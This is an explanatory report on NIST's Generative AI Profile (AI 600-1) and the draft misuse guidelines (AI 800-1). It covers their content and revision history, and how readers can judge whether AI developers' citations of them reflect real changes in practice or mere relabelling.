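# Citations of NIST AI 600-1 and AI 800-1 in AI developers' frameworks, system cards and evaluators' reports

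## What do NIST AI 600-1 and AI 800-1 ask developers to do?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies, so its AI guidance has effect only as far as companies, auditors and other agencies choose to use it. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. Its four parts, called functions, are Govern (setting policies and responsibilities inside the organisation), Map (working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there), Measure (testing for those problems) and Manage (deciding what to do about them). NIST divides each function into numbered subcategories, which are short statements of desired outcomes. Govern 1.1, for example, describes an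 organisation that understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI.

Such general statements fit almost any company. In July 2024, NIST followed them with two more specific documents. AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images, audio or video. AI 800-1, released as a draft, is about preventing people from using the most capable models to do serious harm. A developer that cites either document may have changed its practices to follow it, or may already have been doing what the document recommends. To tell which, readers need to know in some detail what NIST asked for.

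### The Generative AI Profile

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is the formal title of NIST AI 600-1. Without the subtitle or the number, a reader would take it for its parent, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST produced the profile because President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. Eight NIST staff members and guest researchers wrote it: Chloe Autio, Reva Schwartz, Jesse Dunietz, Shomik Jain, Martin Stanley, Elham Tabassi, Patrick Hall and Kamie Roberts. NIST's catalogue entry for the profile dates from July 26, 2024.

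The profile opens with 12 risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
2. Confabulation: false content that a system states with confidence, often known as hallucination.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm or crime.
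4. Data privacy: leaks or unauthorised use of personal information.
5. Environmental impacts of the computing that models need.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
7. Human-AI configuration: people relying on a system too much, distrusting it without reason, or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
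8. Information integrity: cheaper production of misleading content, up to large disinformation campaigns.
9. Information security: easier hacking with AI's help, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic images of child sexual abuse and intimate images of adults made without their consent.
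12. Value chain and component integration: data, models or software from third parties that nobody has properly vetted.

Most of the 12 risks have little to do with mass harm. A hospital worried about false summaries of patient records would find as much to use here as a laboratory worried about bioweapons. NIST included only risks for which it saw existing evidence in 2024 and set aside what it called speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so the list omits the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. On biological weapons, NIST relied on studies that found that chatbots provided minimal help beyond a search engine. Those studies tested models from 2024 and earlier, so they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

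The remaining 35 or so pages of the main text are tables of more than 200 suggested actions. Each action has an identifier, an instruction and tags for the risks it addresses. In the identifier GV-1.3-003, for example, GV stands for Govern (the other functions are abbreviated MP, MS and MG), 1.3 is the AI RMF subcategory on matching the amount of risk management to an organisation's risk tolerance, and 003 marks the third action under it. The instruction is to set up a test plan and response policy before developing highly capable models, and to check periodically whether a model "may misuse CBRN information or capabilities and/or offensive cyber capabilities". Its tags are the first and ninth risks on the list. A line at the foot of the table assigns the whole subcategory to the people responsible for governance and oversight.

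Several other Govern actions are relevant to frontier developers. GV-1.3-002 calls for minimum thresholds in the "go/no-go" decision on deployment. GV-1.2-002 calls for policies on evaluating dangerous capabilities and the robustness of safety measures through internal and external tests, before and after deployment. The actions also call for developers to involve national security professionals where a system might raise national security risks (GV-2.1-004) and to protect whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to the public (GV-2.1-005).

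How much a company commits to by citing the profile depends heavily on which action it means. GV-1.3-007 is to "Devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a generative system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". A company either has such a plan or it doesn't, although NIST leaves the company to decide what is unacceptable. GV-4.2-001 is, in full, "Establish terms of use and terms of service for GAI systems" (GAI means generative AI). Almost any company that sells access to a model does this regardless of NIST. NIST also states that not every action applies to every organisation, so a developer could skip much of the profile and still truthfully claim to be broadly in line with it.

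### The draft guidelines on misuse

AI 800-1 is narrower and more detailed than AI 600-1. The US AI Safety Institute wrote it, and NIST had set up the institute to carry on work under the same executive order. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST announced the first draft on July 26, 2024, alongside the finished AI 600-1 profile, and took comments until September 9. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025 and is the better guide to what the institute wanted from developers.

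The Safety Institute took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. Such a model is broadly trained, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. These tasks include helping non-experts make CBRN weapons and carrying out powerful cyberattacks. A model with safeguards still meets the definition. AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, and this includes making sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of real adults.

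AI 800-1 lists 20 practices under seven objectives. For each practice, it gives recommendations on how to do it well and lists documentation that could show whether a developer did it. Developers may use other practices instead, but the Safety Institute suggests that they keep similar records and explain why the substitute works at least as well. The documentation lists are the most useful part for tracing the influence of AI 800-1, since a developer that had followed a practice closely would have specific documents as evidence.

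The first objective is to anticipate misuse. A developer forecasts what its planned model will be able to do by looking at "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles" that describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that would lead to harm, how the model would help with each task, and what the harm would be. The developer should write these profiles before training starts. For each profile, it estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, counting only what the model adds to the tools that a malicious actor already has. The Safety Institute calls this the marginal risk.

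Next, the developer plans the mitigations needed for each worrying capability it expects, and records evidence that they would be enough. It also draws up an organisation-wide plan covering security, research on safeguards, the decision to deploy, and the concrete steps to take if later tests show the mitigations to be inadequate.

Objective 3 is to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour and that would let a thief run a copy. The Safety Institute recommends assessing threats from insiders as well as hackers, limiting staff access to the weights, and considering controls that take two people to operate. If a developer relies on secrecy to keep a model from being misused, it should go ahead only once the risk of unauthorised access is sufficiently low, and should adjust or halt development if it learns that the risk has grown. For ordinary security measures,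 the draft refers readers to existing NIST cybersecurity standards such as Special Publication 800-53. Despite the similar number, 800-53 is a separate catalogue of security controls, so a company that cites it has not thereby cited AI 800-1.

Measurement, the fourth objective, gets the most technical advice. Developers should test capabilities during training, after training, and again once the model is part of a product. They can start with cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, then use more expensive and precise tests if the results are unclear or worrying. Evaluators should try to get the model's best performance by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further, and should allow for further improvements that a better-resourced attacker could make. They should also check how much the test questions overlap with the training data. Records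 should be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce each evaluation.

Another practice under the same objective is red-teaming, in which a team plays the attacker and tries to get past the safeguards. The team should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker. If it has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task. The Safety Institute also suggests testing the model both with and without its safeguards, to distinguish what the model can do from how well the safeguards work.

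Under objective 5, the developer puts safeguards in place, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model. An appendix lists possible safeguards, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, using classifiers to detect misuse, limiting who gets access, and releasing in stages. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer considers changing or delaying the release. The Safety Institute also recommends a "margin of safety" to allow for methods of attack that will be discovered after release. It describes existing safeguards as often underdeveloped and brittle.

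Under the sixth objective, developers should monitor for misuse after release, respond to incidents (and hold drills, if the risk warrants them), open channels for reports, protect outside researchers and pay bounties for flaws. Under the seventh, which covers disclosure, they should publish transparency reports and update them regularly, for instance with each major version of a model. They should also share their risk management practices with others in the supply chain and report verified cases of misuse to incident databases and other developers.

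As with the profile, these practices vary greatly in how demanding they are. Practice 6.4 includes the recommendation to "Publish a clear safe harbor policy", a promise not to sue external safety researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published one. By contrast, Practice 5.1 is to "Implement safeguards designed to prevent the model from being misused", and a developer can satisfy that wording by training its chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes. The recommendations under Practice 5.1 are harder to satisfy, particularly the one to establish evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, so a reference to the practice alone would be weak evidence of what a developer has done.

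### What the January 2025 draft changed

NIST announced the second draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, attributing the revisions partly to comments from more than 70 experts. It listed five main changes. NIST said it had added an appendix on evaluation methods, two long appendices applying the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse, and a section for others in the supply chain, such as cloud providers, app stores and outside evaluators. It had also put more emphasis on marginal risk and adjusted the guidelines to make them usable for developers who release their models' weights openly.

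The announcement did not list every change from the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to mitigations, and consider the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Weights | "Manage the risks of model theft" | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" |
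| Red teams | Rely on external experts independent of the developer | Treat independence as one factor in choosing the team |
| Release when risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Reports of problems | Channels for employees and contractors | Channels for the public as well |

The most important change is in the first row. The July 2024 draft of AI 800-1 recommended, as Practice 2.1, that each developer decide in advance how much risk was too much and document the thresholds. The January 2025 draft removed that practice and gave its number to a different one. A developer that has published risk thresholds is therefore doing something that the first draft recommended but the second did not explicitly recommend. A citation of "Practice 2.1" is also ambiguous unless it specifies the draft.

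The second draft of AI 800-1 also moved away from the AI RMF's wording. The first draft's stated purpose was to help developers "map, measure, manage, and govern" misuse risk, which are the framework's four functions. The second draft uses "anticipate, measure, and mitigate", though the Safety Institute still recommended using the AI RMF and the profile alongside it. So a company that sorts its practices under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage more likely took those headings from the AI RMF or the profile than from the second draft.

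### Where both documents stand in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1. Neither document was binding even before the revocation. The order had told the Commerce Department to produce guidance, and the department had already done so with AI 600-1.

NIST has left the profile in place. The profile's catalogue entry (Autio and colleagues) carried no withdrawal notice in December 2025, almost a year after the revocation. In a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff still listed the profile as guidance on generative AI in his slides on NIST's priorities. NIST's main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still linked to the parent framework after an update on September 30, 2026. This evidence is indirect, but all of it suggests that AI 600-1 remains final, voluntary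 guidance.

The January 2025 second draft of AI 800-1 is best described as abandoned or dormant, and NIST has not made clear which. Comments closed on March 15, 2025, and NIST has since announced neither a final version nor a withdrawal. Meanwhile, it has continued the series. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2, with comments open until March 31, 2026. NIST's online news list also includes AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, on monitoring systems after deployment. These three documents overlap with parts of AI 800-1, mainly its objectives on measurement and monitoring, but none is a general guideline on misuse.

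The organisation that wrote AI 800-1 has changed its name twice. According to slides from NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. A presentation by NIST (2026) on March 27, 2026 still used the name CAISI. On September 29, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

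CAISI accordingly became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name was in use by October 12, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include helping to develop voluntary standards and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The two long appendices that the Safety Institute added to AI 800-1 cover the same three subjects. The page does not list finishing the guidelines as a task.

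NIST's publication numbers changed as well. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released SP 2400-102, a draft on attacks against machine learning, which it had previously covered under the number AI 100-2. Citations of SP 2400-801 do not refer to AI 800-1, although the same pattern would make that its new number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated November 24, announced SP 2400-801 as a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task.

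## How can a reader tell a changed method from a relabelled one?

Suppose a developer has tested its models for bioweapons risk since 2023, and in 2025 it publishes a policy that lists the same tests under the heading "Measure", with a footnote to AI 600-1. This is retroactive mapping, which means describing an existing practice in the categories of a later document. It isn't dishonest, but it isn't evidence that NIST influenced how the developer tests its models.

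To spot relabelling, a reader has to ask two separate questions: how closely does the developer's wording tie a practice to a NIST document, and would the developer have done the same thing if NIST had published nothing? Developers choose their own wording, so the wording alone can't show whether NIST changed what they did.

### Four kinds of citation

Citations of AI 600-1 and AI 800-1 fall into four kinds. The examples are invented.

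- A named reference mentions a NIST document without stating what anyone did because of it. "We follow developments in AI governance, including NIST AI 600-1."
- An alignment claim states that a practice is consistent with a NIST document, or informed by it. "Our testing before release is consistent with NIST AI 800-1."
- A crosswalk is a table that pairs items in one framework with items in another. One row might have "Launch review board" on the left and "AI 600-1, action GV-1.3-002" on the right.
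- A method citation ties a specific test, threshold or safeguard to a specific NIST practice or action. "Following GV-1.3-002, we do not release a model that answers more than 5% of our restricted biology questions."

Readers can easily overestimate what a crosswalk shows, because it looks more rigorous than an alignment claim. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a guide to comparing cybersecurity and privacy documents, gives NIST's definition, under which a crosswalk records only that two items are related. In the invented row above, the review board might apply exactly the minimum thresholds that GV-1.3-002 calls for, or the company might have no thresholds and the board might just be the committee that would discuss them.

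Scarfone and colleagues also describe more informative ways to map documents. A mapper can record that one item supports another, and whether it is an optional example of how to achieve the other item, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. A developer that filled in those details would tell readers much more about what it does, but not whether it adopted a practice because it had read about it in the other document.

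The method citation also doesn't show whether the company changed its method. Readers can check the 5% limit, but the company may have used it for years before NIST wrote GV-1.3-002.

Academic papers give some idea of how often a citation reflects influence. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in their own papers and how much each had influenced their research choices. About 54% had had minor influence at most, and 17.6% had had a major influence, such as on the choice of theory or method. Companies cite for different reasons than scholars do, so these percentages don't transfer to safety policies. But even scholars, who have a professional duty to credit what influenced them, often cite work that had little influence on them.

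### Adopting a standard for show

When an organisation adopts a standard without really carrying it out, management researchers call it decoupling, or symbolic adoption. Much of their evidence concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared facilities that held an ISO 14001 certificate with facilities that didn't. Overall, the two groups' environmental performance did not differ significantly. Among the certified facilities, only those that had implemented the standard well outperformed the uncertified ones. A customer therefore could not learn much about a facility's environmental performance from the certificate alone.

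Firms seem to comply more fully when someone is checking. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose their level of compliance strategically, based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, what penalties they expected and what they were capable of. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, also stresses internal motives and raises the possibility that the effect of outside pressure isn't linear.

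These findings apply only partly to NIST's guidance. Firms must pass an audit to get an ISO 14001 certificate, whereas NIST offers no certificate for following AI 600-1 or AI 800-1, so a developer that cites them faces even less checking. However, the developer also has less reason to fake compliance, because a certificate can win contracts and citing a dormant draft like AI 800-1 probably can't.

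*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. It scored them on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Some companies may have done more than they published, so the scores are better read as measures of what outsiders could confirm.

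Two of their findings show how little an alignment claim may involve. Fourteen companies received full marks for the commitment to label or trace AI-generated audio and images, but many got them by default because they made no models that produce either. A developer could likewise be "consistent with" parts of AI 600-1 that don't apply to its models. Wang and colleagues also disputed some companies' own accounts. Salesforce, for instance, said its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, fulfilled a commitment on reporting flaws in AI. It got no credit because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

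### Five tests of influence

The tests below are for whether NIST's guidance caused a change in method, rather than just a change in wording. A developer can pass any one of them even if the guidance changed nothing, and each test can miss a change that the guidance did cause.

The simplest test is timing. If NIST prompted a practice, the practice should appear after July 26, 2024, or after January 2025 if only the second draft of AI 800-1 recommends it. This rules out some claims but proves little, because developers were getting similar advice elsewhere. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which asked them to define thresholds for intolerable risk and publish their frameworks, as Samadi (2026) recounts in the essay *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*. Two months later, the first draft of AI 800-1 recommended thresholds too. If a signatory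 published its first thresholds in February 2025, the date is equally consistent with influence from the commitments and from NIST. An earlier date doesn't entirely rule out NIST's influence either, since a developer that knew what NIST was planning might have acted before publication.

If a developer names a specific NIST practice, readers can check whether its own practice matches. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that when a rule on marking AI-generated content names something measurable, outsiders can test whether compliance is merely symbolic. But a specific citation doesn't show that the developer changed its method, because one employee could add NIST's identifiers to every paragraph of an old policy in an afternoon. The result would look more convincing than the work of an engineer who read AI 800-1 closely and redesigned a test because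 of it, but cited nothing.

A reader can best detect retroactive mapping by checking an earlier version of the same document. If the 2023 edition of a developer's policy already contains a 5% limit, NIST's 2024 guidance did not create it. If the limit first appears in 2025, the company may have changed its method or only what it publishes. Companies often keep practices private for years, particularly in security. A new law can then prompt them to publish those practices, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, may have done.

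Readers can also look at developers that don't cite NIST. If they adopted the same practice at about the same time, the cause was probably something that affected everyone, such as pressure from customers. If only the developers that cite NIST adopted it, that is some evidence of influence, but those developers may have been different to begin with. In the White House study, companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. The comparison can also miss real influence, because the two groups will look alike if NIST's advice also changes practice at companies that never cite it. And there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could decide the result.

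Finally, a reader can check whether following the guidance took the developer substantial work or delayed a release. A postponed release or a new study with human participants is harder to explain as public relations than a footnote is. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses the term "proxy compliance" for companies supplying visible signals in place of real mitigation, which happens when the signals are easier to produce and enforcement depends on evidence that outsiders can verify. Substantial work or a delay suggests that a change was real, but it doesn't show that NIST was the reason. A developer might delay a model because its own test results were alarming, then mention AI 800-1 in the announcement. Some real changes also take little work. A safe harbor policy of the kind recommended in Practice 6.4 might take a lawyer a few days to write, and it could matter a great deal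 to a researcher who is afraid of losing an account.

A developer that passes several tests makes a stronger case. However, the timing and earlier-version tests often rely on the same two documents, so passing both may provide only one piece of evidence.

### The example in numbers

Rough arithmetic shows how much stronger a dated, specific change is than a bare citation as evidence of a changed method. The percentages here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

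Suppose there is a 20% chance that NIST's guidance changed a given developer's method. Among 1,000 hypothetical developers, that makes 200 changed and 800 unchanged. Suppose also that 80% of the changed developers cite the guidance, and that 50% of the unchanged ones do too, since a citation takes little effort and looks responsible. Then 160 changed and 400 unchanged developers cite it, so a citation raises the estimated chance that a developer changed its method only from 20% to about 29% (160 of 560).

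Now suppose a reader finds a dated change tied to a numbered NIST practice, and that such a record exists for only 30% of developers whose methods the guidance changed and 2% of those whose methods it didn't. That gives 60 developers with a record in the first group and 16 in the second, so the chance that the guidance changed the method rises to 60 out of 76, or about 79%.

| What the reader finds | Changed developers (of 200) | Unchanged developers (of 800) | Chance that the guidance changed the method |
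|---|---|---|---|
| A citation | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| No citation | 40 | 400 | 9% |
| A dated change tied to a numbered practice | 60 | 16 | 79% |
| No such change | 140 | 784 | 15% |

The strength of each kind of evidence depends on how much more common it is among developers that changed their methods than among those that didn't. A citation is 1.6 times as common (80% against 50%), and a dated change tied to a NIST practice is 15 times as common (30% against 2%). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by either ratio gives the same answer as counting developers. Multiplying by both ratios for the same developer would count the citation twice, because the dated change already includes one.

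The 79% depends heavily on the assumption that only 2% of unchanged developers could produce such a trail. If 10% could, perhaps because they added NIST's numbers while rewriting their policies for a new law, the figure would fall to about 43%. It's therefore worth checking earlier versions and other developers even when a citation looks precise. The figure would also fall, to about 44%, for a reader who started at 5% instead of 20% before seeing the dated change.

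### Mistakes in the other direction

A missing citation doesn't prove that NIST had no influence. An engineer might adopt AI 800-1's suggestion to test models with and without safeguards, and see no reason to mention it in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. The suggestion might also reach the company through a contractor who never said where it came from. One reason Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed authors directly is that outsiders who judge citations from the surrounding text can miss influence that the author didn't spell out.

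In the table, finding no dated change lowers the chance of influence only slightly, from 20% to 15%. Evaluators call evidence such as a dated change a "smoking gun", and according to the evaluation guide BetterEvaluation, failing to find one weakens an explanation without eliminating it. Finding no citation lowers the chance further, to 9%. This assumes that most developers that changed their methods would cite the guidance. If companies rarely credit their sources, a missing citation should lower the chance by less.

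Relabelling can still be useful. Samadi argues that NIST is important because it standardises the vocabulary organisations use to document and communicate AI risk, beyond any one company's rules for releasing a model. If two developers both report "marginal risk" as AI 800-1 defines it, a reader can compare their results more easily, even if neither has changed a test. A crosswalk can also save an auditor hours of searching. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments alongside the actions it has taken, but note that the page doesn't establish whether those actions are sufficient.

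Readers may mistake better labels for better control. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that regulatory pressure leads organisations to build visible governance structures, such as ethics committees and formal reports, without a matching increase in control over what they deploy. The paper is conceptual and does not measure this effect. A developer could largely resolve the question in its own case by stating what it changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within about six months of making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did.

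## Did NIST's guidance come from the developers' own practice?

Much of AI 800-1 came from the developers' own practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy on severe risks before NIST released the first draft in July 2024, and that draft cites all three. So when one of these companies follows a recommendation in AI 800-1, it may well have been doing so before NIST made the recommendation.

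When a developer cites NIST for a practice that developers already followed before the guidance, it is mapping that practice to the guidance retroactively. For the leading developers, the only recommendations that can help show whether NIST influenced them are those that none of them was publicly following in July 2024.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
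| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 tells the Commerce Department to write guidelines for developers of powerful models |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
| July 26, 2024 | NIST releases the Generative AI Profile and the first draft of AI 800-1 |
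| September 9, 2024 | Comments on the first draft close |
| November and December 2024 | NIST announces results of government tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
| January 15, 2025 | NIST releases the second draft |
| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish safety frameworks |
| March 15, 2025 | Comments on the second draft close |

The basic idea of all three company policies is that a developer decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, tests for them, and goes ahead only if the model lacks them or has adequate safeguards. Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, described this practice to NIST in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, 2024). They named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developers that already made high-stakes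 decisions this way. They wrote that most developers seemed to start from threat models and then define tiers of capability, partly by studying how much a model helps people with a harmful task. AI 800-1 recommends similar steps in a similar order.

At least one action in the Generative AI Profile has the same problem. GV-1.3-002, on minimum thresholds for deployment, describes a kind of rule these three developers had already adopted.

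The dates leave open whether governments prompted some of this work. For the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Meta prepared one of the policy documents that NIST cites. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks after President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to write guidelines, so both could expect official guidance. Anthropic's policy is the clearest case of a company acting unprompted, because it came out six weeks before the order.

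### What the drafts cite developers for

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft of AI 800-1 used company documents mainly as examples of how to carry out a practice. For the list of threat profiles, it cited the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies and one from Magic, a coding startup. For summaries of how developers monitor their models for misuse, it cited policy documents from Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon's cloud business, Inflection and OpenAI. Its examples of sharing the methods and results of pre-release tests were OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, Anthropic's model card addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a Google DeepMind paper on testing for dangerous capabilities.

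The draft also drew on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its recommendation for a margin of safety cites METR's work on how much a model's performance can improve after training.

The draft cites research papers rather than company documents for other recommendations, namely risk thresholds, safe harbors, bounties and special access for outside researchers.

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute dropped the ten company policies it had cited for threat profiles and monitoring. It cited an updated version of only one, Anthropic's, as a reference for forecasting how much a model might improve as people build better tools around it. It kept its citations of the system card, the addendum and the Google DeepMind paper. It also added a recommendation that developers align their transparency reports with existing public commitments, including the Seoul ones.

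Developers' work also appears throughout the new appendices, mostly on technical points:

- OpenAI's study of AI-aided biological threats is an example of an uplift study that covers several stages of an attack.
- OpenAI's o1 system card, along with the government tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supports the observation that leading models often match human experts on simple biology tasks, which makes such tasks less useful for ruling out risk.
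- Google's Project Naptime supports giving models proper cybersecurity tools during a test.
- An OpenAI report on influence and cyber operations supports monitoring accounts over time for signs of hacking.

The institute cited METR's guidelines here too, for its advice to tune a test setup on one set of tasks and score the model on another. Its advice to include human participants in biology tests cites a blog post critical of OpenAI's testing, "OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear".

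A footnote is also weak evidence that developers influenced NIST, because NIST could have written a practice first and looked for a company example afterwards. But who had the idea matters little for judging later citations. The footnotes show that published examples of these practices already existed when NIST recommended them, so the same practices shouldn't be attributed to NIST when they appear in later documents.

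### What commenters asked for

Companies could also shape the guidance by commenting on it. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, sent its comments on September 9, 2024. It praised the draft's attention to security and asked the institute to clarify whether the draft was using a marginal risk approach, what counted as relevant expertise, how to balance transparency against the danger of disclosing too much, and how models differ from the systems built on them. It also asked for consistency with existing guidance, naming the AI RMF and a report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency.

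NIST made the change the Forum requested on marginal risk. In the first draft, NIST already told developers to compare a model's help with what a malicious actor could get elsewhere, but didn't use the term. The Forum quoted the NTIA report's definition, and the second draft states that it applies to marginal risk and cites the NTIA report there. The match is close, but other commenters may have asked for the same thing. The change was also fairly small, since the Forum was asking NIST to name something already in the text. Still, an explicit marginal risk approach tends to favour developers, because dangerous information from a model adds little to its assessed risk if anyone can find that information with a search engine.

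The Forum got about half of what it wanted on transparency. It argued that publishing the details of evaluations could help malicious actors, and could spoil the tests if the questions ended up in training data. The second draft allows developers to limit who sees sensitive details, for example to national security authorities only. But it still recommends reproducible records of each evaluation, and it adds prompts and inference parameters (the settings used to run the model) as examples of what to record.

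Schuett and colleagues asked for a bigger change. They distinguished risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the probability and severity of harm. For instance, a developer might refuse to accept more than a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a pandemic. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate. They considered risk thresholds more principled, but thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and letting the capability thresholds guide release decisions, as several developers already did.

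The second draft moved part of the way towards this. It replaced risk thresholds with matching expected capabilities to mitigations. This combines the two elements of a capability threshold, but the draft doesn't include a recommendation that developers set in advance the level at which a mitigation becomes mandatory. It is therefore closer in form to the leading companies' policies than the first draft was, and less strict than the GovAI researchers' proposal. The researchers based their argument on *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the same paper the institute had cited in support of its original recommendation.

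Their clearest success was a much smaller proposal, to add physical security to Practice 2.2 alongside cybersecurity and protection against insiders. In the second draft, Practice 2.2 includes planning for "information security and physical security practices". The researchers had taken the idea from a G7 code of conduct, so a suggestion from governments reached NIST through a think tank, and developers' policies may not have played any part.

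Several of the researchers' other requests failed. They wanted NIST to recommend a safety framework of the kind described in the Seoul commitments, and a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also wanted the most demanding practices to apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The second draft's seven objectives include none of these, although the organisation-wide plan in Practice 2.2 serves some of the purposes of a safety framework. The researchers also suggested using "dangerous capabilities" consistently, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI used the term. The institute removed its own term, "capability of concern", from the glossary but did not add a definition of "dangerous capabilities".

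Civil society groups also had mixed results. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which works on civil rights in technology, and Data & Society, a research institute, jointly objected to the exclusion of bias, discrimination and hallucination from the first draft. They argued that people can deliberately misuse models to discriminate, and that harms such as non-consensual sexual images fall mostly on women and LGBTQ+ people. NIST kept the narrower scope. CDT still called the second draft "a marked improvement" and wrote that it took up several themes from the earlier comments. CDT particularly welcomed the new advice for companies other than the original developer. The GovAI researchers had also wanted more on other companies, particularly compute providers.

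The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, asked for the objectives to follow a model's lifecycle, from before training to the analysis of incidents. It also asked for separate objectives for collecting information about misuse and for responding to it. The second draft of AI 800-1 includes a diagram that places the objectives along the AI lifecycle, but monitoring and response still share an objective.

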